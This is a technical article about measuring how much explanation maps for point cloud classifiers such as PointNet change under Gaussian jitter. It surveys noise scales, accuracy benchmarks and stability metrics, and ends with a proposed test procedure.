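# Stability of point cloud explanations under added Gaussian noise

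## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and Gaussian noise

A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with three coordinates. Laser scanners and depth cameras record objects in this form, and software can also make a cloud by sampling points on the surface of a computer model. Neural networks classify point clouds by the kind of object they show. People can't tell why a network chose one class over another by reading its weights, so researchers often add an explainer, a method that produces an explanation map. The map assigns each point, or each group of points, a score meant to show how much it mattered to the prediction.

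Suppose a cloud of 1,024 points has the shape of an airplane. The network classifies it as "airplane", and the highest scores in the explanation map lie on the tail fin and the wing tips. Someone then shifts every coordinate by a small random amount. The cloud still looks like the same airplane, only a little fuzzier, and the predicted class is still "airplane". But in the new map, the highest scores lie on the engines and the nose. This casts doubt on any conclusion from the first map that the network recognises airplanes by their tails.

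The explanation map in the example lacks stability, which is how little a map changes when the input changes slightly and the predicted class stays the same. Faithfulness is how well the map reflects what the network relied on, and a map can have either property without the other. The small random shift in the example is Gaussian noise, also known as jitter. Few published tests of explanation maps use plain jitter, and results for one kind of input change may not hold for another. It therefore helps to know what the network does with a point cloud and how big a "small" shift is.

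### From 1,024 points to a class

Much of the research uses ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-aided design models of man-made objects in 40 classes, with 9,843 models for training and 2,468 for testing. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the network of the same name, turns these models into point clouds in the usual way. It samples 1,024 points evenly over each model's surface and scales the result to fit a unit sphere, which has a radius of 1. Because of this scaling, a shift of 0.01 is one percent of the sphere's radius, whether the object is a cup or an airplane.

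PointNet is simple enough to follow by hand. In its basic form, one small network takes the three coordinates of a single point and turns them into 1,024 numbers, the point's features. It does this for every point separately, with the same weights each time, so at this stage no point has any influence on another. Then comes max pooling. For each of the 1,024 features, the network keeps the largest value that any point in the cloud produced and throws away the rest. What remains is one list of 1,024 numbers for the whole cloud. A final classifier, with layers of 512 and 256 units, turns that list into 40 scores, one per class, and the highest score gives the prediction. In symbols, with h for the per-point network and γ for the classifier:

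f({x₁, …, x_N}) = γ( max( h(x₁), …, h(x_N) ) )

where the maximum runs over the points, feature by feature.

The points of a cloud have no natural order, so the network should give the same answer however a file lists them. Max pooling meets this requirement because a maximum does not depend on order. Averaging would also meet it, but Qi and colleagues measured 87.1 percent accuracy on ModelNet40 with the maximum and 83.8 percent with the average. Max pooling discards most of the per-point numbers before they reach the classifier, so only the critical points, those that supply at least one of the maxima, determine the output.

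The full PointNet adds two alignment steps, which raise the accuracy to 89.2 percent. In the first, a miniature PointNet computes a 3-by-3 matrix from the whole cloud, and the main network multiplies every point by this matrix before any other processing. The second step transforms the features in a similar way later in the network. Because the matrix depends on the whole cloud, noise that moves one point can also slightly change the coordinates that the per-point network receives for all the others.

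PointNet does not use information about each point's neighbourhood, but two of its best-known successors, PointNet++ and DGCNN, do. PointNet++ groups the points within a fixed radius of a chosen centre, summarises each group with a small PointNet, and repeats the process over larger and larger regions. DGCNN links each point to its k nearest neighbours, computes features on the links, and redraws the links from the new features at each layer.

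Most explainers for these networks fall into two families. A gradient-based explainer computes how fast the class score would change if each of a point's coordinates moved slightly, and scores the point by the size of those rates. A surrogate explainer runs the network on many altered copies of the cloud, for instance with groups of points missing, then fits a simple model to the outputs and uses its coefficients as the scores.

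### How large is a small shift?

Write x for the original cloud, as a list of 3N coordinates. The jittered cloud is

x' = x + e, with each coordinate of e an independent draw from N(0, σ²).

Here N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The only number to choose is σ, and papers usually report it without context, as in "σ = 0.01". Whether that is a lot of noise depends on what it is compared with.

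One measure of the noise is the length of the whole shift e, treated as a single vector in 3N dimensions. Each coordinate contributes sigma squared to the expected squared length, so the length is about sigma times the square root of 3N. For N = 1,024 the square root is 55.4, so sigma 0.01 gives a length of 0.55. With so many coordinates, the length varies by only about one percent from draw to draw. This is the figure to compare with theorems and attacks that limit the total change to a cloud. Individual points move much less, about 0.016 on average at sigma 0.01. The whole-cloud length would be the same if a single point moved 0.55, more than a quarter of the sphere's width, and the others stayed put.

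Sigma can also be compared with the gap between neighbouring points. If 1,024 points are scattered at random over a unit sphere, whose surface area is 4π, there are about 81 points per unit of area. For a random scatter, the mean distance to the nearest neighbour is one half divided by the square root of the density, or about 0.055 here. A sigma of 0.01 is roughly a fifth of that distance, and a sigma of 0.05 is nearly equal to it.

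| Sigma | Length of the whole shift | Average distance a point moves | Sigma as a share of point spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.016 | 18% |
| 0.02 | 1.11 | 0.032 | 36% |
| 0.03 | 1.66 | 0.048 | 54% |
| 0.05 | 2.77 | 0.080 | 90% |

These figures somewhat understate the effect of the noise, because most objects have less surface area than the sphere around them. If an object has a quarter of the sphere's area, its points are half as far apart, and sigma 0.01 is then over a third of the spacing. Noise distorts thin parts most. When the two faces of a wing are 0.02 apart, jitter of sigma 0.02 thoroughly mixes their points, while the seat of a sofa in the same dataset would only look rough.

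Some authors avoid the problem by scaling the noise to the spacing between points. *Random Walk on Point Clouds for Feature Detection* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which finds edges and corners without a classifier, measures spacing as the mean distance from a point to its nearest neighbours and sets the noise at 0.01 to 0.05 of that distance. In the classification benchmarks, noise of 0.05 is measured against the sphere's radius and is nearly as large as the spacing itself, so it is almost twenty times the noise that 0.05 denotes in this paper.

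The effect of Gaussian noise depends on its direction as well as its size. On a roughly flat patch of surface, two of the three directions run along the surface and one is perpendicular to it. Noise along the surface has much the same effect as sampling the object again, while noise perpendicular to it adds roughness that the object did not have. Alonso, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Beyond Defenses* that a robust classifier should respond weakly to changes along the surface and strongly to changes that leave it. Gaussian noise always contains both, with about a third of its squared length perpendicular to the surface, so sampling alone cannot account for a changed explanation map.

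### Other changes to the input

*Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) sorts the corruptions found in real point clouds into seven elementary kinds, one of which is jitter, and introduces ModelNet-C, a test set with five levels of each. Its jitter is the noise defined above, with sigma from 0.01 to 0.05. The other six kinds include outliers (10 to 50 extra points at random places inside the sphere), random deletion of a quarter to three quarters of the points, deletion of local patches, and rotation about each axis by up to 6 degrees at the mildest level and 30 at the harshest.

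A network that is robust to one of these corruptions may not be robust to another. PointNet kept 79.7 percent accuracy under jitter, averaged over the five levels, and 87.6 percent under random deletion, but fell to 12.1 percent with outliers. PointNet++ did nearly the opposite, with 62.8 percent under jitter and 81.9 percent with outliers. The networks' designs account for much of this difference. A stray point in empty space can produce unusually large features and so determine many of PointNet's maxima, while the fixed search radius in PointNet++ leaves most stray points out of the groups on the object.

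Error rates differ widely even among types of noise. In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested six networks on their benchmark ModelNet40-C, which separates Gaussian noise from uniform noise, impulse noise (a large shift to a few of the points) and background noise (extra points in the surrounding space). Average error was 15.6 percent for Gaussian noise, 33.2 percent for impulse noise and 48.0 percent for background noise. Impulse and background noise leave most of the original points unmoved, so a few points far out of place can evidently do more harm than slight shifts to a thousand points.

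Targeted shifts, also called adversarial, differ from jitter in a more basic way, because an attacker uses the network's own gradient to choose the direction in which each point moves. Alonso and colleagues ran a twenty-step attack of this kind, with a cap on how far any coordinate could move, and accuracy fell from 89.95 to 11.35 percent for PointNet and from 91.41 to 7.50 percent for DGCNN. A short calculation shows why random noise lowers accuracy much less. Let g be the gradient of the class score with respect to all 3N coordinates. To a first approximation, jitter e changes the score by the inner product of g and e, which has standard deviation σ‖g‖. A shift of the same length as the jitter, but pointing straight along g, changes the score by σ√(3N)‖g‖, which is 55 times that standard deviation for 1,024 points. The approximation assumes that the network is close to linear over the whole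 distance, which is doubtful at a length of 0.55, so the factor is only a rough guide. Still, it is reason enough not to assume that results about attacks on explanation maps also apply to jitter.

Jitter applies the same noise distribution to every coordinate of every point, but a real laser scanner's error varies from point to point. In *ModelNet40-E* (2025), Alonso, Li and Li simulate a scanner whose error grows with distance and with the slant of the surface. The standard deviation is (a + b·r)(1 + c·(1 − cos θ)), where r is the distance from sensor to point and θ is the angle between the beam and the surface normal. They also add a bias, k·(1 − cos θ), which pushes slanted points consistently one way, and turn a random fraction of the points into outliers. In the middle of the "heavy" range, the standard deviation is about 0.016 for a surface that faces the sensor from two units away,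 and about 0.040 for one slanted at 60 degrees, which also gets a systematic offset. An explanation map could shift under such error simply because one side of the object is noisier than the other, a difference that jitter cannot produce.

Jitter is useful for studying explanation maps because every point keeps its identity. Point 17 of the original cloud is still point 17 of the jittered cloud, in a slightly different place, so one can subtract its old score from its new one and do the same for all 1,024 points. Rotation and targeted shifts also preserve this correspondence. Adding outliers or deleting points breaks it, since some points then have a score in only one of the maps. A second scan of a real object has no point-by-point correspondence with the first.

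If the software resamples the cloud after adding the noise, the correspondence between original and noisy points is lost. An explainer that scores groups of points may also form different groups from the jittered coordinates. At sigma 0.05 the average point moves 0.08, further than the typical gap to its neighbour, so two adjacent points can roughly swap positions. If their scores swap too, a point-by-point comparison registers a change, even though a person looking at the two coloured pictures would see none.

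### How accuracy falls

It makes sense to check accuracy under noise before looking at explanation maps, because an explanation's stability is only in question when the noise leaves the predicted class unchanged. The earliest test was in the PointNet paper, where Qi and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to each point, plotted accuracy against the size of the noise, and judged the network robust.

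During training, they jittered every cloud with a standard deviation of 0.02, more than a third of the typical point spacing, and kept the correct label. Steady accuracy at sigma 0.01 or 0.02 therefore shows mainly that the training worked. Likewise, if an explanation map from a network trained this way barely changes at sigma 0.01, the reason may be the training rather than the explainer, and the finding may not hold for a network trained without jitter.

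Ren and colleagues removed this advantage by forbidding training on any of the seven changes in the test. The networks were trained with only random scaling and random translation. PointNet's accuracy fell from 90.7 percent on clean clouds to 79.7 percent under jitter, DGCNN's from 92.6 to 68.4, and PointNet++'s from 93.0 to 62.8. Ren and colleagues connect the smaller drop for PointNet, the oldest and simplest of the three, with its lack of local operations. This is plausible, because jitter of nearly a full point spacing scrambles the fine geometry of a neighbourhood, which PointNet doesn't use. DGCNN is also vulnerable because small shifts can change which points it links together, as Alonso and colleagues noted in 2026. Training on objects that had been deformed and spliced together also helped. With it, Ren and colleagues found that PointNet reached 85.0 percent under jitter and DGCNN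 77.4, though PointNet lost about two points on clean clouds.

Sun and colleagues report smaller drops in accuracy for the same three networks, with error rates rising from between 7.0 and 9.3 percent on clean data to between 14.4 and 16.6 percent under Gaussian noise. Their paper describes five levels of severity but does not give the sigmas, so the gap between the two benchmarks is probably due more to the amount of noise than to the networks.

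The clearest figures for accuracy at a stated sigma are for transformers, which cut the cloud into small patches and weigh the patches against one another. In *Point Cloud Understanding via Attention-Driven Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two transformers on ScanObjectNN, a collection of scanned real objects in 15 classes. On the version of the data that keeps some background around each object, Point-MAE classifies about 90 percent of the clean clouds correctly. Its accuracy fell to 77.5 percent at sigma 0.01 and 47.2 percent at sigma 0.03. The other transformer, PointGPT-S, was slightly more accurate under noise, at 78.6 and 51.5 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to reliance on a few patches that receive most of the attention. Hiding those patches during pre-training raised Point-MAE's accuracy under noise to 81.8 and 60.6 percent, which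 is still a loss of about nine points at sigma 0.01, a noise level many people would call negligible.

The problem persists in more recent networks. *MAMVI* (Kong, Jung and Jung, 2026) reports that Point-MAE has an accuracy of 59.12 percent under the Gaussian noise of ModelNet40-C. PointNet's error of 14.4 percent in the 2022 test corresponds to 85.6 percent accuracy on the same benchmark. The two networks had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, but it does show that a newer network is not always more robust to noise.

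Kong and colleagues then raise the accuracy from 59.12 to 82.35 percent by test-time adaptation, which means adjusting the network to the noisy data while it is in use. Their method hides different patches of each incoming cloud, averages the predictions, and takes one training step on the normalisation layers to bring the separate predictions closer to the average. This complicates the study of explanation maps because the network that classifies the jittered cloud has slightly different weights from the one that classified the clean cloud, so part of any change in the map may come from the adjusted weights.

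Accuracy falls more under simulated scanner error than under jitter, at least for the older designs. The table compares the jitter results with those from ModelNet40-E. SimpleView, in the last row, turns the cloud into flat images from several viewpoints and classifies those images.

| Network | Clean, Ren and colleagues | Jitter, mean over sigma 0.01 to 0.05 | Clean, Alonso and colleagues (2025) | Light scanner error | Heavy scanner error |
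|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.7% | 79.7% | 88.9% | 65.1% | 33.8% |
| PointNet++ | 93.0% | 62.8% | 91.6% | 70.9% | 16.2% |
| DGCNN | 92.6% | 68.4% | 88.8% | 60.1% | 37.0% |
| SimpleView | 93.9% | 77.4% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 63.0% |

In PointNet's row, the light setting degrades performance more than jitter that goes up to 0.05, even though its sigma is only roughly 0.01 to 0.02 in unit-sphere terms, allowing for the different scaling of the objects. The outliers are the likely reason. The light setting turns 0.5 to 1.5 percent of the points into strays, which would be 5 to 15 points in a cloud of 1,024, and stray points are what PointNet handles worst.

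These accuracy figures also give a minimum for the share of predictions that noise changes. If accuracy drops by 24 percentage points, as DGCNN's does in the jitter column, then at least 24 percent of the clouds changed class, and probably more, since some changes go from one wrong class to another. The minimum is 11 percent for PointNet and 30 percent for PointNet++. A test of stability has to exclude clouds whose predicted class changed, because maps explaining "airplane" and "guitar" ought to differ. The remaining clouds are easier for the network to classify. They also differ by network and sigma, so a comparison of two networks at sigma 0.05 may use rather different sets of objects.

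The network's confidence cannot replace this check either. Alonso and colleagues found in ModelNet40-E that confidence stays too high as scanner error grows. For PointNet++, the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened from about 6 percentage points on clean clouds to 64 under heavy error. They also measured how well low confidence identifies wrong predictions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PointNet++ scored 0.91 on clean clouds and 0.58 under heavy error. Someone with a single noisy scan and no clean version of it therefore has little evidence for judging whether the noise has already changed the class that the map is supposed to explain.

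## How the stability of an explanation is measured

The explainer scores the airplane twice, once from the clean cloud x and once from a jittered copy x'. This gives two lists of scores, a(x) and a(x'), with one score per point, or one per cluster if the explainer treats groups of nearby points as single units. A stability measure reduces the difference between the two lists to one number. Many such measures exist, and their results conflict so often that calling an explanation stable means little without naming the measure.

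### Distances between two maps

The most direct measure for jitter is the average change of the map over many draws of the noise e:

S_avg(x) = average of ‖a(x + e) − a(x)‖, over draws that leave the predicted class unchanged

The double bars denote the length of a list treated as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. S_avg measures the effect of typical jitter, so a drastic change that occurs once in a thousand draws hardly affects it. It also depends on the units of the scores. If one explainer's scores are ten times as large as another's, its S_avg is too, even when the maps have the same pattern. Dividing each map by the sum of its scores fixes this, as does using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) uses. Neither remedy shows where on the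 object the scores changed, and many small changes all over the airplane can add up to the same distance as one large change at the tail.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, look at the largest change instead of the average. Their max-sensitivity is

S_max(x, r) = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Testers estimate the stability of an explanation by drawing random inputs within a radius r of the original and keeping the largest change in the explanation. This estimate can be too low but never too high, and it rises with the number of draws, so a value from 10 draws is not comparable with one from 1,000. The radius limits the shift of the whole cloud, which is much larger than the jitter in each coordinate. Jitter with a sigma of 0.01 shifts a cloud of 1,024 points by a total length of 0.55, so a test with r = 0.01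 covers only jitter with a sigma of about 0.0002. The definition also sets no condition on the predicted class, so testers have to add one.

The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, is a rate of change:

L(x) = max ‖a(y) − a(x)‖ / ‖y − x‖, over inputs y close to x

For each input, they searched for the worst y with an optimiser that uses earlier trials to choose the next one. The search was limited to 200 trials, or 40 for the slower surrogate explainers LIME and SHAP. They note that no value of L is ideal in general, so L is useful only for comparing explainers.

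S_max is never larger than r times L, but L can be infinite. Suppose a map jumps by 0.2 at a boundary near x. If y lies 0.1 away, the ratio is 2, and if it lies 0.001 away, the ratio is 200. Yeh and colleagues point out that gradient maps of common networks have such jumps, while S_max stays finite as long as the scores are bounded. For jitter at a single sigma, dividing by the distance adds almost no information, because all the shifts have nearly the same length. Dividing is more useful for comparing one sigma with another.

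Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ran one of the few tests with plain Gaussian noise, on images of handwritten digits. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanation maps changed considerably. The changes were largest for LIME and for occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records how far the class score drops. They showed only one digit with three noisy copies, so the example doesn't establish how often this happens. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) still reports average sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate for classifiers of satellite images, along with separate measures of faithfulness.

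### Ranks and top sets

People rarely read the exact scores on a map. They look at which parts rank highest, so many tests compare ranks. Spearman's rank correlation, for n points or clusters without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Kendall's version looks at every pair of items and asks whether both maps put them in the same order. If a share p of the pairs agree, Kendall's correlation is 2p − 1. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings and average 0 for unrelated ones.

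*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six explainers on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between different explainers' maps of the same prediction was below 0.5. Jitter that lowers the correlation between two maps from the same explainer to 0.5 therefore changes the map about as much as switching to another explainer does.

Rank correlation gives the bottom of the list the same weight as the top, which can be misleading. Suppose a map has 32 clusters and a reader looks only at the top six. If jitter leaves those six in place and shuffles the other 26 at random, Spearman's correlation averages 0.46, even though the reader sees the same six clusters in the same order. If the top six instead trade places with the next six, keeping their order, the correlation is 0.92, even though the reader now sees six different clusters. In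 gradient maps for a basic PointNet, all points that supply none of the maxima score exactly zero, so the correlation also depends on how the software ranks ties.

The Jaccard index compares only the top-k sets, the k items with the highest scores in each map. For sets A and B it is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE*, brought it to point clouds, with 32 clusters and the top 20 percent highlighted, which is six clusters. If the two top-6 sets share m clusters, their union has 12 − m, so

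J = m / (12 − m)

Many image studies use the top-k intersection instead, which is simply m/k.

| Shared clusters | Jaccard index | Top-k intersection | Probability for two random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 24.7% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 43.6% |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25.4% |

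The Jaccard index falls by 0.29 when one of six clusters is lost and by another 0.21 when a second is lost. An index of 0.5 therefore means that four of the six clusters are the same, rather than three. Ahmadi and colleagues report a mean of 0.78, which lies between five and six shared clusters, but this is for clouds with an extra ball of points, not for jitter.

Two random sets of 6 clusters, drawn from the same 32, share 1.1 clusters on average and have an average Jaccard index of about 0.11. This chance level depends heavily on k, the number of clusters in each set, and rises to about a third when k is 16. A reported index of 0.4 is therefore well above chance when k is 6 but only slightly above it when k is 16.

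The index also reflects only which clusters are in the top set, not their scores. If the sixth and seventh clusters have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can swap them and lower the index from 1 to 0.71. The index doesn't change if the top cluster loses half its score but stays in the top six. Reporting the index for several values of k, alongside a measure that uses the scores themselves, shows both cases.

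### Near misses and moving clusters

All the measures so far match items by their label. If the highest score moves from one point on the tail fin to the point beside it, they count this exactly like a move from the tail to the nose. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, show how much this matters for images. They count a top pixel of the new map as a match if it lies within w pixels of any top pixel of the old one:

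tolerant overlap = |N_w(S) ∩ T| / k

S and T are the old and new top-k sets, and N_w(S) is S together with all pixels in a window around its members. In tests on two datasets of small grayscale images, plain top-k intersection was near 40 percent, and a one-pixel tolerance raised it above 90 percent.

Part of that rise comes from a higher chance level. The handwritten-digit images have 784 pixels, and the test used the top 100. If 100 pixels were scattered at random, the 3-by-3 windows around them would cover about 70 percent of the image, so a random new set would score about 0.7. Important pixels tend to lie close together, which lowers this figure, but a tolerant measure still needs its own chance level. The problem is worse with 32 large clusters. If each cluster has five neighbours and a match with a neighbour counts, two random top-6 sets score about 0.75. For point clouds, applying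 the tolerance to single points, with a radius of about one point spacing, therefore makes more sense than applying it to whole clusters.

In a recent paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues smooth the maps before comparing them. They replace each pixel's score with the mean over a 3-by-3 window, then divide each map by its total so that it sums to 1. Their spatial agreement score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the maps. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap.

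Their results show how far measures can differ on the same maps. For one network that classifies skin lesions, plain gradient maps before and after a targeted change had a spatial agreement of 0.75 but scored only 0.29 on structural similarity, a standard image measure that also has a maximum of 1. Which explainer looked best also depended on the measure. Under speckle noise, Grad-CAM++, which builds coarse maps from a late layer of the network, had a higher spatial agreement than SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input (0.83 against 0.75). But Grad-CAM++ did much worse on plain distance, where lower is better (25.3 against 9.6). A broad region of high scores can stay in place while the individual scores within it change a great deal.

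A version for point clouds would average each point's score over its neighbours within a small radius. Both maps should use the neighbours from the clean cloud, since jitter does not change which points are neighbours on the real object. However, a radius in space groups points from the upper and lower faces of a thin wing. Measuring distance along the surface avoids this but requires an estimate of the surface.

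Clusters also create a matching problem. Ahmadi and colleagues form them with k-means, which groups points around centres, and farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already picked. Jitter can change which point is farthest, and each later pick depends on the earlier ones. Cluster 7 may then be part of the tail in one map and part of the wing in the other, which would make comparing clusters by number meaningless.

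The simplest solution is to form the clusters once, on the clean cloud, and let every point keep its cluster in all noisy copies. This isolates the effect of noise on the scores. Someone who uses the explainer on a new scan can't do this, because the software forms new clusters each time. To test the whole process, one can give every point the score of its cluster and compare the scores point by point, but the result then drops even when only the cluster boundaries shift. For example, if each of the top six clusters stays in place but trades a quarter of its points for points outside the old top six, the Jaccard index of the two point sets is 0.60, although the same parts of the airplane matter in both maps.

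### Average and worst-case change

Random noise and a deliberate search for the most harmful change measure different kinds of stability. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017), the classic comparison, applied both to 512 correctly classified photographs, with the same cap on how much any pixel could change. The random version raised or lowered every pixel by a fixed amount, with the sign chosen at random, which is similar but not identical to adding Gaussian noise. The targeted version took 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the explanation map most, and kept only results with the same predicted class.

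Targeted changes did far more damage than random ones, but random changes still had a surprisingly large effect on which pixels ranked highest. With a random shift of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the old and new maps shared fewer than 30 percent of their top 1,000 pixels on average, for all three explainers in the test. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far the centre of mass of the scores moved, which matched what people see in the maps better than the other measures did. Random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Kamath and colleagues later reached the same conclusion, arguing that top-k intersection makes random noise look as harmful as an attack because the measure penalises shifts of one or two pixels. The early result is therefore good evidence that individual pixel rankings are fragile, but weak evidence that random noise moves the explanation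 to another part of the object.

How much worse the worst case is depends on the network. Suppose the class score is a smooth function of the coordinates. A gradient map, before the explainer condenses each point's three rates into one score, then changes by roughly He, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of H give how strongly it stretches each of 3N perpendicular directions. Jitter changes the map by about

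σ √(s₁² + s₂² + … )

while the worst shift of the same length changes it by σ √(3N) s₁. For 1,024 points the ratio of worst to typical lies between 1, when the map responds equally to all directions, and 55, when it responds to only one. A worst-case result on its own thus leaves the effect of jitter uncertain by a factor of up to 55. The calculation fails for networks whose gradient changes in jumps, and Ghorbani and colleagues had to replace such a network with a smooth approximation to carry out their attack.

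Repetto and colleagues made a more recent comparison, using speckle noise instead of random signs. In the skin-lesion network, the spatial agreement of Grad-CAM++ was 0.83 under speckle and 0.62 under attack. For SmoothGrad it was 0.75 and 0.78, so the attack reduced agreement no more than the noise did. They did not match the noise and the attack in size, and accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.73 under speckle, so some of the maps probably explain different classes. Still, the order of the explainers reverses between noise and attack, so ranking them under attack cannot replace testing them with noise.

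### Changes in the network and changes in the explainer

A map that changes under noise isn't necessarily at fault. The network may reach the same class by a different route, and a faithful map ought to change with it. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, make this argument and propose measures that take the network's behaviour into account. Write z(x) for the values in an internal layer and h(x) for the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Their three measures divide the same change in the map by three different quantities:

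relative input stability = max ‖(a(x) − a(x')) / a(x)‖ ÷ ‖(x − x') / x‖

relative representation stability = max ‖(a(x) − a(x')) / a(x)‖ ÷ ‖(z(x) − z(x')) / z(x)‖

relative output stability = max ‖(a(x) − a(x')) / a(x)‖ ÷ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖

The maximum is taken over slightly changed inputs with the same predicted class. The divisions inside the bars are done entry by entry, and a small minimum value for the last term of each formula prevents division by zero. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable map.

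For PointNet, a natural choice of z is the list of 1,024 numbers that max pooling passes to the classifier. Suppose jitter changes a map by 40 percent. If the pooled list also changes by 40 percent, the ratio is 1, and the map may reflect a real change in what the network computes. If the pooled list changes by 2 percent, the ratio is 20, and the explainer is the more likely cause. The class scores alone would not distinguish these cases, because very different pooled lists can produce the same scores.

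Relative representation stability separates the explainer's instability from the network's more clearly for surrogate explainers than for gradient maps. A gradient depends on the slope of the class score, which can change sharply while the pooled values hardly move. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that in such a case the gradient map is correct for both inputs, and that the fragility comes from the network. A high relative representation stability value therefore doesn't prove that a gradient explainer has added any instability of its own.

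Agarwal and colleagues tested these measures on tables of personal data, such as credit records, and the formulas need a change for point clouds. Software usually centres a cloud on the origin, so many coordinates are close to zero. A shift of 0.01 counts as a tenfold change for a coordinate of 0.001 but as about one percent for a coordinate of 0.8. A few points near the middle planes of the object then dominate the relative input change, and moving the object sideways would alter the result. Gradient maps with many zero scores cause the same problem in the relative change of the explanation. Dividing the length of the whole change by the length of the whole list, ‖a(x) − a(x')‖ / ‖a(x)‖, avoids most of these problems.

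In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead average the change in the map over inputs close to x whose score for the predicted class differs from the original by at most a fixed amount δ. To find such inputs, they train a small image generator for each picture. Their measure ranked explainers in the same order on well-trained and poorly trained networks, whereas the ranking under an older sensitivity measure depended on the training. This supports their claim that the measure reflects the explainer more than the network. However, a similar score for one class is weaker evidence of an unchanged computation than a similar internal representation, and the generated images are not made by adding Gaussian noise.

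Plain noise with sigma 0.03 caused the network to misclassify roughly half of the noisy copies of one small photograph. At sigma 0.04, the network still classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. An average over those 25 would describe an unusual subset rather than the effect of the noise, so any test that discards misclassified copies should report how many it kept.

### Variation without any noise

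Some explainers give a different map each time they run on the same cloud, which is called rerun variation. The surrogate explainers of Ahmadi and colleagues, for example, switch each cluster on or off at random in 1,000 altered copies of the cloud, and a new set of copies gives slightly different scores. If a test runs such an explainer once on the clean cloud and once on the jittered one, the difference between the two maps includes both rerun variation and the effect of the jitter.

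The two can be separated with squared distances. Let V be the average squared distance between the map from a single run and the mean map over many runs. Two runs on the same clean cloud then differ by an average squared distance of 2V. A run on the clean cloud and a run on the jittered one differ by

D² + V + V'

where V' is the rerun variation on the jittered cloud and D is the distance between the two mean maps, which is the effect of the jitter alone. If the total is barely above 2V, the jitter has done almost nothing. Averaging each map over R runs divides V and V' by R. Using the same random on-off patterns for both clouds also cancels much of the rerun variation, provided that the clusters are the same.

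Rerun variation also limits how much of a ranking deserves attention in the first place. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) run an explainer 50 times on each input and estimate the distribution of every feature's score. They then measure how far two distributions p and q overlap:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance d applies the Jaccard idea to the score distributions of two features. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A map is called k-stable if k is the largest number for which d exceeds a chosen threshold for every pair among the top k features. If the scores of two features follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, d is about 0.55 when their means are s apart, 0.81 at 2s and 0.98 at 4s. So a top-6 set is trustworthy only if the gaps between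 the leading scores are several times the variation between reruns.

A random explainer serves as the baseline. On four tabular datasets, SHAP generally had the longest reliable rankings, while the weakest of the three real explainers sometimes did little better than the baseline. The measure covers only repeatability, so an explainer with no random component gets the maximum score no matter how its map responds to jitter or how wrong the map is.

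### A test procedure

These points lead to the following test of an explanation map under Gaussian noise.

1. **Choose a range of sigma.** Values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 cover the range from barely visible roughness to noise nearly as large as the gap between points. Give each value as a share of the point spacing too, and state whether the network saw jitter during training.

2. **Fix the clusters.** Form them on the clean cloud and carry each point's cluster over to the noisy copies. If users of the explainer would normally recompute the clusters, test that separately, with scores compared point by point.

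3. **Measure rerun variation before adding noise.** Run a randomised explainer about 50 times on the clean cloud and compute the Jaccard index between pairs of runs. If the top six clusters already vary, use a smaller k or average more runs per map. The noisy copies need the same number of runs per map as the clean cloud.

4. **Keep only noisy copies with an unchanged prediction.** Draw around 100 copies per sigma and report the share that remains. To compare two networks, use only clouds for which both keep a reasonable share of the copies.

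5. **Compute more than one measure.** The Jaccard index shows whether the top clusters stay the same, a distance between normalised maps shows changes in the scores, and a smoothed or tolerant measure shows whether scores moved to a neighbouring point or across the object. Average over the copies of each cloud first and then over clouds, because 100 copies of one airplane are still one airplane. Next to the mean, give the value that the worst 5 percent of copies fall below, which depends much less on the number of draws than the single worst result.

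6. **Report the chance level.** For top-6 sets of 32 clusters it is about 0.1. For smoothed and tolerant measures, shuffle the scores among the points and compute the measure again.

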